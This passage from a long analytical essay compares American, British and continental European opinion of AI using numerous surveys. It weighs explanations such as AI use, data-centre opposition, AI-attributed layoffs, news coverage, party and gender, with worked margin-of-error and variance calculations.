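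Britons were well above average for nervousness, at 62 per cent, and far below average for excitement, at 29 per cent. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that excitement had fallen by eight points in a year. The share of Britons who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026. Ipsos suggests that AI may not have lived up to the hype, noting that only 35 per cent of Britons felt it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Across the 32 countries, the average for a similar question was 54 per cent.

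Americans, Canadians and Australians also tend to be more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere, according to Ipsos, and Americans were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. But the main contrast in the Monitor is between Europeans and North Americans, who are on average more nervous, and Asians and Latin Americans, who are more excited and more likely to see mainly benefits. So although Americans and continental Europeans differ, both are relatively wary by world standards.

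### Are daily users calmer?

Gallup's results for two countries, as Antipov reports them, show how worry varies with use:

| Use of AI | Worried, United States | Worried, Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 68% | 54% |
| Less often | 80% | 72% |
| Never | 74% | 69% |

Daily users of AI were the least worried in both countries, but worry did not fall steadily as use rose. People who used AI less than daily were the most worried, although the difference between them and people who never used it was small enough to be due to chance.

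The six-point difference between Americans who use AI daily and those who never have may also be due to chance. If about 300 of the Americans interviewed used AI daily and 250 had never used it, the margin of error on that difference is 7.6 points. The 12-point difference between daily and less frequent users is less likely to be chance, since its margin is about 6.6 points if there were 400 less frequent users. On the same assumptions, the 15-point difference between Canadians who use AI daily and those who never do is well outside its margin of eight points.

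Trust is much more strongly linked to use. Among Americans, 45 per cent of daily users trusted AI completely or to a large extent to give accurate information, compared with 26 per cent of weekly users, 15 per cent of people who use it less often and 8 per cent of those who never have. The contrast is plausible, because daily users get some idea of whether AI is accurate but learn little about what it will do to the job market. A user who finds it very accurate might worry more about being replaced.

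The link between AI use and worry has at least three possible explanations. Using AI may make people worry less, people who worry less may be more willing to use it, or something else may affect both. Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality is "the biggest unanswered question".

Age, rather than AI use itself, might explain why users seem less worried. In the Ipsos survey, 68 per cent of Generation Z workers, the youngest group, said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 46 per cent of baby boomers, so frequent users are probably younger than other people. In southern Europe, where young people are much less concerned than older people, this age difference alone would make users look less worried. Age is a poor explanation in the United States, where by 2026 adults under 30 were slightly more concerned than average.

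How often people use AI also cannot explain why Americans worry more than Canadians. Worry was 14 points higher among American daily users than Canadian ones, and Americans also worried more at the other two levels of use. Even if daily use does calm people, and every American started using AI daily and became as relaxed as today's American daily users, worry in the United States would fall only from 74 to 68 per cent. That would still be the highest figure in Gallup's survey, just above the Dutch one.

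### Two patterns between countries

Dessewffy's argument in Social Europe rests on a comparison between countries, in which Spaniards use chatbots more than Americans and Britons do and continental Europeans are less negative about AI. Gallup's comparison seems to show the opposite pattern. Its seven rich Western countries have both more daily use and more worry than the rest of the sample, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

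Other data support Dessewffy's pattern among Western countries. The late 2025 surveys behind YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* provide figures for eight countries on both weekly personal use of AI and net scores for its impact on society. Countries with higher weekly use tended to be more positive (a correlation of about +0.6), but eight countries are too few to rule out chance, and the United States fits badly. Weekly use was 37 per cent in both the United States and Canada, but the American net score was 21 points lower.

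Gallup's pattern is a contrast between two groups of countries, not a general rule that more use goes with more worry. Singaporeans were the heaviest users in the survey, with 46 per cent using AI daily, and 89 per cent of those aware of it felt something positive about it. In China the figures were 35 and 90 per cent. Gault reports that positive feelings generally increased with a country's use of AI, though the United States was an exception.

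The two patterns can both be true, even if users are calmer than other people in every country. Take three invented countries:

| Country | Use AI daily | Worried, daily users | Worried, everyone else | Worried, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and anxious | 30% | 60% | 72% | 68% |
| Rich and relaxed | 50% | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Poor and relaxed | 10% | 30% | 42% | 41% |

In each country, daily users are 12 points less worried than everyone else. Comparing only the two rich countries would suggest that use goes with less worry, as Dessewffy concludes, while comparing the anxious country with the poor one would suggest the opposite, as in Gallup's contrast between the West and other countries. Neither comparison reveals the 12-point difference between individuals, because the general level of worry also varies by country, which could come from politics, the labour market or the news.

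Drawing conclusions about individuals from national totals in this way is called the ecological fallacy. Dessewffy's reading of low use as scepticism depends on such an inference. It would be more convincing if the people who avoid AI were also the ones who think it does harm. Mandate could check this in its individual survey responses.

Gallup's figures for individuals suggest that use accounts for little of Mandate's 15-point gap. Spaniards were 18 points ahead of Americans in weekly chatbot use. If another 18% of Americans became regular users, and they were 12 points less negative than other people, the American negative share would fall by about two points (0.18 × 12). With the 18-point difference between daily and less frequent users in Canada, it would fall by about three. This calculation is rough because it applies differences in worry between daily users and other people to opinions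 about harm and to weekly use. It also ignores any effect that users have on friends and colleagues who do not use AI, so widespread use could be more reassuring than the individual figures suggest.

Low use is not a reliable sign of worry either. The Dutch had the highest weekly use in YouGov's late 2025 surveys, at 43 per cent, and the second-highest level of worry in Gallup's. More than two-thirds of Americans who use AI every day are worried about it. Some of them may use it because their employer expects them to or because colleagues do, and others may find it useful while disliking how it is developing.

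### Change over time

Landymore (2026) reports in the Futurism article *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that Americans are using AI more than ever while viewing it negatively. According to Pew figures given by prorevnews (2026), a blog that quotes the article, 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and a quarter used them daily.

Over the same two years, concern about AI in Pew's surveys hardly changed. Using AI could still reassure people without visibly changing the national trend. If each new user became 12 points less likely to be concerned, a 16-point rise in use would lower the national figure by only about two points. Sampling error or a year of bad news about layoffs could hide a change of that size.

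Gallup interviewed each person only once for its 37-country results, so they cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed after they started using AI. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be more informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same Americans twice in 2026, and many changed their answers about AI's impact. Those changes do not yet show whether using AI affects opinion, because that would require comparing people who started using it between the interviews with similar people who did not.

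Even then, people's reasons for starting to use AI would matter. Someone who starts because a new job requires it may become more optimistic because of the job, and someone who starts for fear of falling behind may already be more worried than most. An experiment could address this by giving a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access to AI and some training, then asking both halves the same questions several months later. The questions should cover accuracy, personal benefits and harm to society separately, because people may come to trust a chatbot's answers without feeling any better about its effect on other people's jobs.

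## Data centres and layoffs as explanations

Dessewffy's main explanation for the gap is that Americans already feel the harms of AI data centres and layoffs, while those harms are still largely hypothetical in continental Europe. If he is right, Americans who live near data centres or do work that AI can take over should be more negative about AI than other Americans. Britons, who are nearly as negative as Americans, should face these harms on nearly the American scale. The harms should also have appeared before the gap did.

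### American opposition to data centres

Social Europe reports that 63 per cent of Americans told Mandate that a data centre next door would be bad news, 31 to 42 points more than in European countries. That gap is more than twice as wide as the gap in opinion about AI's effects.

Other American polls from 2026 mostly agree with Mandate's. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent opposed a local AI data centre in March, and the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, put opposition at 65 per cent. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that a poll overseen by the Harvard researcher Stephen Ansolabehere found only 32 per cent opposed and 40 per cent in favour. The wording may explain some of the difference, because Gallup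 and the Virginia researchers both asked about data centres for AI, which are less popular than data centres in general.

Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, describes how quickly opinion changed between two surveys by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project:

| Share of Americans | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 32% | 58% |
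| Strongly oppose one | 17% | 36% |
| Say data centres are bad for the country | 18% | 41% |
| Say data centres are bad for the communities they are in | 25% | 44% |
| View AI unfavourably | 41% | 51% |

The most common concern in September, chosen by 44 per cent of people, was that data centres use too much energy and raise bills. Fewer chose the use of scarce water (38 per cent), less reliable electricity (29 per cent) or secretive approvals that give residents little say (24 per cent).

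Pew found a similar change over a shorter period. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that between January and August the share calling data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent. The share calling them mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 per cent.

Opposition to data centres has led to hundreds of local bans and blocked or stalled an estimated 68 billion dollars' worth of projects, according to Cole's *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (2026). Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a complete ban in June 2026, and New York State began a one-year pause on permits for large data centres in July, according to GZERO's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition to some 1,500 planned data centres as a series of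 separate local fights, with motives ranging from light pollution to fear of AI itself.

### Building and protest in Europe

The United States has 5,427 data centres, according to GZERO, or about 16 per million people. Industry directories list roughly 500 each in Britain and Germany, or about seven and six per million respectively. These counts do not account for size, so they probably understate the American lead in the giant sites that AI companies are building.

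Europeans have faced some of the same problems, though. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, a far larger share than in the United States. The Dutch government temporarily blocked new permits for the largest data centres in 2022, after a public dispute over a site that Meta planned at Zeewolde. In Spain, a campaign called Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying up my river") opposes data centres because of drought. In 2025 the British government approved a data centre in Hertfordshire that the local council had refused.

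Dessewffy is therefore reasonable to say that local opposition has not gripped the continent as it has the United States, but the burdens of data centres are already real in parts of Europe. Ireland and the Netherlands would be the most useful countries for testing his explanation, because they had disputes over data centres before most Americans did, but neither is among the six continental countries he names. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern about AI in the Netherlands was slightly below the continental average, so the Dutch dispute does not seem to have made people there unusually worried.

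### Does opposition to data centres turn people against AI?

Opposition to data centres might make people more negative about AI, but people might also oppose data centres because they already dislike AI. In the second case, Mandate's 63 per cent would be a result of American attitudes to AI and could not explain them.

Some researchers favour the second view. The consultancy Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May 2026 and found that their attitudes to new data centres were closely linked to their views of AI (RCPmag, 2026). *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes the University of Virginia researcher Maura Austin as saying, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

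In the Virginia study that Cole describes, researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred a nuclear plant to a data centre. They expected data centres to benefit their town the least, but to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. A third of those judging a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. Only 15 per cent of those judging a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of these were sceptical. People also thought data-centre developers were the most likely to break promises or harm the community for gain.

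Cole concludes that the backlash is not about data centres, but much of this evidence suggests that it is. If people object because a building uses local resources and provides few jobs, they are objecting to the building. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of AI's reputation, because a data centre differs from a warehouse in water use, electricity use and jobs as well as in its link to AI. An experiment could isolate that effect by describing the same building to everyone and telling only half of them that it will run AI.

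The blogger Andy Masley argues that opposition to data centres is mainly about the buildings. He admits that this conclusion suits him, since he thinks many of the environmental claims against data centres are wrong. His best evidence is Gallup's open question about why people oppose them. Half of opponents mentioned resource use, but by his calculation only 14 to 27 per cent mentioned AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, because Americans now support data centres less than coal plants, which do more physical harm to their neighbours. This argument holds only if people know how the harms compare, and half of Americans now believe that data centres raise their energy bills.

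In the Virginia survey, the median American who did not support a local data centre said they would do so for a one-time tax rebate of 10,000 dollars, while 22 per cent said they would need more than a million. An objection to AI itself should be harder to overcome with money, although the rebate was hypothetical and people might respond differently to a real offer.

The Navigator figures suggest that opinions of local data centres and of AI are partly separate. Opposition to local data centres rose by 26 points in nine months, but unfavourable views of AI rose by only ten, so growing dislike of AI accounts for at most ten of the 26 points in net terms. If opposition to data centres automatically turned people against AI, unfavourable views of AI should have risen much more. Some of the ten-point increase may still have come from the dispute over data centres.

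### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, separately counted 214,218 by the end of November, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

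Goldman's total of 208,000 jobs is small compared with the American labour market, at about 0.13 per cent of the roughly 160 million on payrolls. It averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, and announced job cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent in the first 11 months of the year, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI accounted for 21 per cent of those cuts.

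An employer that blames layoffs on AI has not necessarily replaced anyone with it. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to say it is modernising. Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI before the software can do their work. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money that paid for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is doing the work.

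Challenger's monthly figures also change too abruptly to measure how much work AI is taking over. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements dominate the count, and some are for plans that will take years to carry out.

However, the count misses jobs that disappear without an announcement, through hiring freezes or because managers do not replace people who leave. Goldman's own model put AI's net effect at a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the average number of announced cuts. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished and seldom go to people laid off from fields such as graphic design.

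Statistics on occupations provide better evidence than employers' explanations. GZERO cites Stanford University research that found employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6 per cent. The effect on young people appears much larger. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Stanford study estimated in August that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies could have contributed to both differences. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman considers the effects visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

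The best 2026 evidence for Britain comes from the opinions of employers and workers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of the British public believed in April that AI was mainly replacing workers, but only 15 per cent of 506 senior managers said it was doing so in their own organisation. More than half of the managers said it was mainly assisting staff. Managers may be reluctant to admit that they are replacing people, but the difference suggests that many Britons believe AI is causing job losses they have not seen at work.

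Dessewffy gives no layoff figures for continental Europe. Fewer reported AI layoffs there could mean fewer people are losing work, or only that employers mention AI less often. Dismissing staff is slower and more expensive in much of continental Europe than in the United States, so companies there may be more likely to stop hiring instead, which is harder to count.

### Do people closer to the costs dislike AI more?

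Navigator's regional results seem to support Dessewffy. AI's net favourability score was −18 among rural Americans, −9 in suburbs and +2 in cities. Midwesterners were the most negative by region, and Boudreau notes that data-centre construction is concentrated in rural areas, the Midwest and the South. But rural Americans also differ from city dwellers in age, politics and income. And while two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, 87 per cent of existing ones are in urban areas, according to Pew figures in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). If negative views of AI came mainly from living near a working data centre, city dwellers should be more negative than rural Americans.

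More direct evidence suggests that distance matters little. A Pew poll from April, reported by Axios, found that living near an existing or planned data centre had little effect on people's views of the facilities. In Milltown's survey, only 8 per cent of opponents knew of one near their home. State polls collected by Pluribus News also show that opposition was no higher where more data centres are being built. In Georgia and California, where construction is concentrated, 47 per cent opposed local data centres, compared with 51 per cent in South Dakota, which has far fewer. The AI industry and its critics both told Politico that attitudes change when a project comes close (Bordelon and Miller, 2026, *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*), but both may be thinking of the people who turn up at meetings.

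Even a large effect on neighbours would hardly change the national figure. If 8 per cent of Americans had a data centre nearby and were 20 points more negative about AI because of it, the national share would rise by only 1.6 points. Electricity bills could have a wider effect, since data centres can raise prices for people who live far away. But in Gallup's March survey, worry about energy was only weakly linked to opposition. Among people worried about its availability and cost, 73 per cent were opposed, compared with 65 per cent of those who were not. The gap between people who worried about the environment and those who did not was 26 points.

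The same arithmetic applies to layoffs. If each of the 208,000 people in Goldman's count had 20 friends and relatives who became negative about AI because of the layoff, that would be about 4.2 million people, or 1.5 per cent of American adults. Layoffs can affect national opinion only if people hear about strangers losing their jobs or expect to lose their own.

The growing concern about AI among Americans under 30 is the best sign that exposure at work matters, since young workers' employment seems to have suffered most. British students fit this explanation less well. They were more likely than the British public to expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest (34 per cent to 22), but also more likely to call AI positive for humanity (43 per cent to 24). Worry about the economic effects of job losses was almost identical among British workers, students and young people, at 68 or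 69 per cent. A better test would compare designers and customer-service staff with nurses and plumbers of the same age in one survey.

Britain as a whole does not fit the data-centre explanation well. Relative to population, it has less than half as many data centres as the United States and about as many as Germany. Yet in YouGov's late 2025 surveys, Britons were as negative as Americans about AI's impact on society, and much more negative than Germans. Canada does not fit well either. GZERO reports that 68 per cent of Canadians would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, much like Americans, but in the YouGov surveys Canadians were almost evenly divided over AI. Public First later found Canadians much more negative, so the mismatch may not have lasted.

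A bigger problem is that the gap appeared before most American voters opposed nearby data centres and before most of the layoffs attributed to AI. Pew found a gap of about 13 points between Americans and continental Europeans in the first half of 2025, and YouGov found a similar divide that August. That same month, a poll by the news site Heatmap, cited by Masley, found American voters evenly split on a nearby data centre. By May 2026, 71 per cent were opposed. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Subtracting both periods from Challenger's total leaves only about 17,000 cuts for 2023, 2024 and December 2025 together.

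Data centres and layoffs therefore cannot have created most of the gap, though they may have made American opinion of AI worse since. Gallup, Quinnipiac and Public First all found that Americans' views of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, as data centres and layoffs were both increasing.

### News, technology companies and national mood

If few people experience these costs directly, most probably learn about them from the news. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* reports that, in January 2026, 67 per cent of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. Masley attributes the backlash mainly to years of stories about water and electricity. But people who already dislike data centres may also follow the subject more closely, so coverage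 may not explain all of the 25-point difference.

News could explain the British result better than the direct effects of data centres and layoffs can, because Britons can read and watch American news without translation. The same goes for Australians. But the amount of news does not explain the gap, since the French and Germans were slightly more likely than Americans to have heard a lot about AI in 2025. For news to explain it, English-language coverage would have to include more stories about harm than French or German coverage does. A pollster could check this by comparing French and English speakers in Canada, who live under the same national government.

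Distrust of technology companies is another possible cause. The Virginia experiment found much distrust of data-centre developers, and Milltown's respondents linked data centres with the power of big technology firms. Masley objects that Americans like most of the companies concerned. Only 5 per cent strongly disapprove of Google, 7 per cent of Microsoft and 8 per cent of Amazon, and even Meta's Facebook has a positive net score. These figures do not rule out distrust, because people can like a company's shopping site and still distrust its promises to a town council. A more serious difficulty is that Europeans share this distrust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys that found distrust of technology executives on both sides of the Atlantic. Distrust could explain the gap only if it were much stronger in the United States and Britain, or if people there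 connected it more closely with AI.

Americans may also be negative about AI because they are negative about most things. Tom Brookes, a researcher at Milltown, told Axios that AI is arriving when Americans "already feel angry, insecure and pessimistic". But Mandate's own survey of August 2025 showed that many continental Europeans are gloomy too, and they are less hostile to AI than Americans are. A general bad mood should also make Americans reject other unpopular projects. In Gallup's March survey, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, ten points below the record high for such plants and 18 points below opposition to AI data centres.

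## Differences by party and by gender

Data centres, layoffs and national pessimism leave much of the gap between Americans and continental Europeans unexplained, so party politics is worth checking. Dessewffy claims in Social Europe that left-wing hostility to AI is specific to Britain and the United States, and that men everywhere are more positive about AI than women. Both claims can be compared with other surveys.

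### Republicans and Democrats

Until recently, Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* implies that 59 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2023, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats. The Democratic figure had been 31 per cent in 2021.

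The 2025 figures support Dessewffy's view that geography matters more than ideology. In Pew's survey that year, concern averaged 37 per cent across the six continental countries he names and was about 13 points higher among both Republicans and Democrats. But they also count against calling American hostility left-wing, because the two parties were equally concerned.

In 2026 surveys, Democrats are the more negative party on every question below:

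| Survey | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Negative impact on society over 20 years | 37% | 43% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Negative impact on the United States over ten years | 36% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm than good in daily life | 52% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very concerned about AI | 28% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Very or somewhat concerned | 78% | 89% |

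The party gaps on overall harm are small. Pew's gap is probably real, since its margin of error is under four points, but Annenberg's five-point gap could be due to chance. Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* reports a wider gap in a poll of voters, in which 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI and 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Democrats were therefore at least 14 points more negative.

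The parties may be moving apart on AI. Axios (2026) reports that 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. However, the party gap in Annenberg's surveys did not widen between spring and summer.

Opinion also does not seem to split simply between left and right, because independents were more negative than Democrats in the Fox News poll (64 per cent) and in Annenberg's summer survey (46 per cent), although Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents.

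### Why harm and concern can divide parties differently

Pew's question about concern and excitement shows which feeling is stronger, but not how strong it is. A mildly uneasy Republican and an alarmed Democrat can both answer "more concerned than excited". Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were, and the gap between the parties was 21 points for "very concerned" but only 11 for "very" and "somewhat concerned" combined.

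People can also be concerned about AI for different reasons, and some reasons count for more when they judge its overall effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 per cent of Democrats expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans. The figures for jobs were 66 and 50 per cent. The parties were closer on privacy, at 74 and 65 per cent. In the spring survey, 57 per cent of each party expected AI to benefit medical research. A Republican worried mainly about privacy may be as concerned as a Democrat worried about privacy, jobs and the environment, but see less harm overall.

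Expectations of government could have a similar effect. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. People who worry about AI but trust the government to control it have less reason to predict that it will harm society. Party loyalty may partly explain the gap in trust. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center.

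Still, the American data do not establish that the parties differ more on harm from AI than on concern about it. Pew asked about concern eight months before it asked about harm, and opinions may have changed in between. Quinnipiac asked about both in the same week and found a wider party gap on concern.

### Left and right in Europe

In Britain, worry about AI is common among voters who have left the governing Labour Party for rivals on either side. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, analyses a survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025. Among people who had voted Labour in 2024, these were the shares concerned and excited about AI's future:

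| Current voting intention | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 58% | 32% |
| Reform UK (right-wing populist) | 74% | 18% |
| Greens (left-wing) | 79% | 13% |

People who had moved left and people who had moved right were almost equally concerned, and both were much more concerned than those who had stayed. Stone also sorted the whole sample into six groups by attitude to AI. In the most worried group, where 97 per cent were concerned, 28 per cent intended to vote Green and 25 per cent Reform, so it is hard to describe the group's hostility as left-wing.

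Stone argues that anxiety about AI is changing how people vote, but a single survey cannot show that AI made anyone leave Labour. People who have lost faith in the government may be gloomier about AI for that reason. His figures also leave out Reform and Green supporters who did not vote Labour in 2024.

For continental Europe, English and colleagues break down use of AI by party, but not opinions of it. Only 25 per cent of German Green supporters never used AI in their personal lives, a smaller share than among other Germans. Supporters of the radical right, including Vox in Spain, Fratelli d'Italia in Italy and Marine Le Pen in France, were the most likely never to use it. Some of these differences may come from age, since Green supporters in Germany are younger than average.

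This is consistent with Dessewffy's claim that the continental left is not hostile to AI, but the evidence is indirect because many people use AI while disliking its effects. He leaves out left-wing voters in Germany and France, who matter most for his argument because the German and French publics were more negative than Poles or Spaniards in YouGov's surveys.

### Who counts as progressive?

Dessewffy does not explain how Mandate identified "progressive" voters. Mandate could have asked people to place themselves on a scale or sorted them by the party they support, and the two methods can select quite different people.

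Political scales are hard to match between countries. In most countries, Pew Research Center asks people to place themselves on a scale from "Extreme left" to "Extreme right", but it asks Americans whether they are conservative, moderate or liberal. A Pole who favours generous pensions but opposes abortion might choose the left or the right, depending on which issue comes to mind.

Sorting respondents by party has other problems. The Democratic Party includes many moderates who might support a centrist or centre-right party in Europe. In Hungary, many left-leaning voters have backed the centre-right Tisza party because it was the main rival to Viktor Orbán's Fidesz. Counting Tisza supporters as progressive would include many conservatives, while leaving them out would exclude much of the Hungarian left.

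A narrow definition also produces small samples. If Mandate interviewed 1,550 Poles, a party with 8 per cent of the vote would have about 124 supporters in the sample. The margin of error on a negative share of 35 per cent would be more than eight points, even before weighting. Mandate could address much of this problem by publishing results for both definitions.

### How far apart are men and women?

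Women are more negative about AI than men in all of these surveys:

| Survey | Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, February 2026 | Negative impact on society | 36% | 43% |
| Quinnipiac, United States, March 2026 | More harm than good in daily life | 49% | 61% |
| Stone, Britain, December 2025 | Concerned about AI's future | 64% | 74% |
| Pew, Britain, 2025 | More concerned than excited | 32% | 47% |

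The gap between men and women is often larger for positive views of AI than for negative ones. In Pew's American survey, 22 per cent of men expected AI to have a positive impact on society, compared with 11 per cent of women. English and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to call AI's impact on society positive, by 14 points in the Netherlands and seven in both Poland and Spain.

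Poushter and colleagues found women more concerned than men in only "some countries", while Dessewffy found a gap in all nine countries. These findings may be compatible, because Pew would not normally report a gap small enough to be due to chance, and some of Dessewffy's nine may be that small.

### Deepfakes and other explanations

Dessewffy suggests that deepfakes explain part of the gap between men and women. In Stone's survey, 51 per cent of British adults were extremely concerned about fake photographs and videos, the highest figure for any of 14 effects of AI. But men and women differed most on children's safety, by 14 points. Some of that concern could be about sexual deepfakes of teenagers, so the result does not rule out his explanation.

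Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that concern about deepfakes and misinformation is especially common among women and older voters. The respondents described no longer knowing what is real, which is a different complaint from harassment.

The main problem with Dessewffy's explanation is that the gender gap is at least as wide on subjects that have little to do with deepfakes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent of women and 36 per cent of men expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, a gap of 17 points, compared with 12 for daily life. In the Netherlands, English and colleagues found a 20-point gap in the share expecting AI to help the economy, six points wider than the gap on society. In Poland, the gap on the economy was 15 points, about twice the gap on society. Harassment may add to women's distrust of AI in general, but it is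 unlikely to be the main cause.

Women's lower use of AI explains little of the gap between men and women in the United States. Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, although men were 11 points ahead in 2024. Men are still more likely to use them daily, by 27 per cent to 20. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users of AI expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 54 per cent of non-users. Even if use caused that entire 25-point difference, men's seven-point lead in daily use would lower the share of men with a negative view by less than two points (0.07 × 25). Women may also benefit less from chatbots, since 25 per cent say chatbots help their productivity, compared with 35 per cent of men.

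The gap in use between men and women is wider in some European countries. In France, 32 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women used AI weekly for personal purposes. In Spain, the figures were 46 and 36 per cent. By the same calculation, the difference in use would still account for less than three points.

The jobs women hold are a more promising explanation for the gender gap. Women hold most clerical jobs, and much of that work is writing and record-keeping that AI can do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39 per cent of employed women were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 23 per cent of employed men. A full test would compare men and women in the same occupation, because women may also worry more than men when both do the same work.

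Attitudes to risk could explain why the gender gap appears on so many subjects. Researchers have long found that women, on average, rate hazards such as nuclear power and pollution as more serious than men do. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 17 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men said they would still rely solely on the human. However, risk attitudes do not fully explain the gap, because people may be cautious for good reasons, such as having less money to fall back on if they lose a job.

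Pew notes that teenage girls are also more negative about AI than teenage boys, as are female AI experts compared with male ones. Few teenagers have careers to lose, and experts know the technology well, so neither occupation nor unfamiliarity can fully explain the gap. Several causes probably contribute, and none of these surveys can separate their effects.

### Could either difference explain the gap between countries?

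Women make up about half of adults in every country that Mandate polled. If one country had two percentage points more women than another, and women were 12 points more negative than men, its larger share of women would raise its national figure by only a quarter of a point.

Gender could still matter if women were unusually negative in one country. In Pew's 2025 figures, for example, British women were almost as concerned as the average American, while British men were less concerned than the average continental European. But this effect can explain only a small part of Mandate's 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans. If women were 12 points more negative than men in the United States and seven points more negative on the continent, American men would still be 12.5 points more negative than continental men, and American women 17.5 points more negative than continental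 women.

Party differences are also too small to explain the gap between Americans and Europeans. If every American had answered as Republicans did in the 2026 surveys by Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac, the share of negative answers would have been three points lower. The Fox News poll would allow for a larger effect, but it measured general favourability towards AI, and only among voters.

Opinions about AI vary more within countries than between them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in answers.

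Someone's country, sex or party is a poor guide to what that person thinks of AI, even with a 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans. In a group with equal numbers of Americans, 50 per cent of them negative, and continental Europeans, 35 per cent of them negative, the overall share is 42.5 per cent, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.425 × 0.575, or about 0.244. Each half of the group is 7.5 points from the overall share, so the variance between them is 0.075², or about 0.0056, which is 2.3 per cent of the total. By the same calculation, a 12-point gap between men and women accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variance, and a six-point gap between parties for less than half a per cent.

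## What Americans and Europeans want done about AI

Americans and continental Europeans differ over AI's effects, but Dessewffy concludes in Social Europe that both want rules rather than bans, with people in English-speaking countries favoring restraint and those on the continent favoring guardrails.

None of the Mandate figures he gives comes from a question about regulation. He argues instead that people don't take up a technology this fast out of naivety, so they must see its benefits, and that a ban would be bad politics. That is plausible, but plenty of people who drive every day want lower speed limits, and heavy use of AI tells us little about which limits people would accept.

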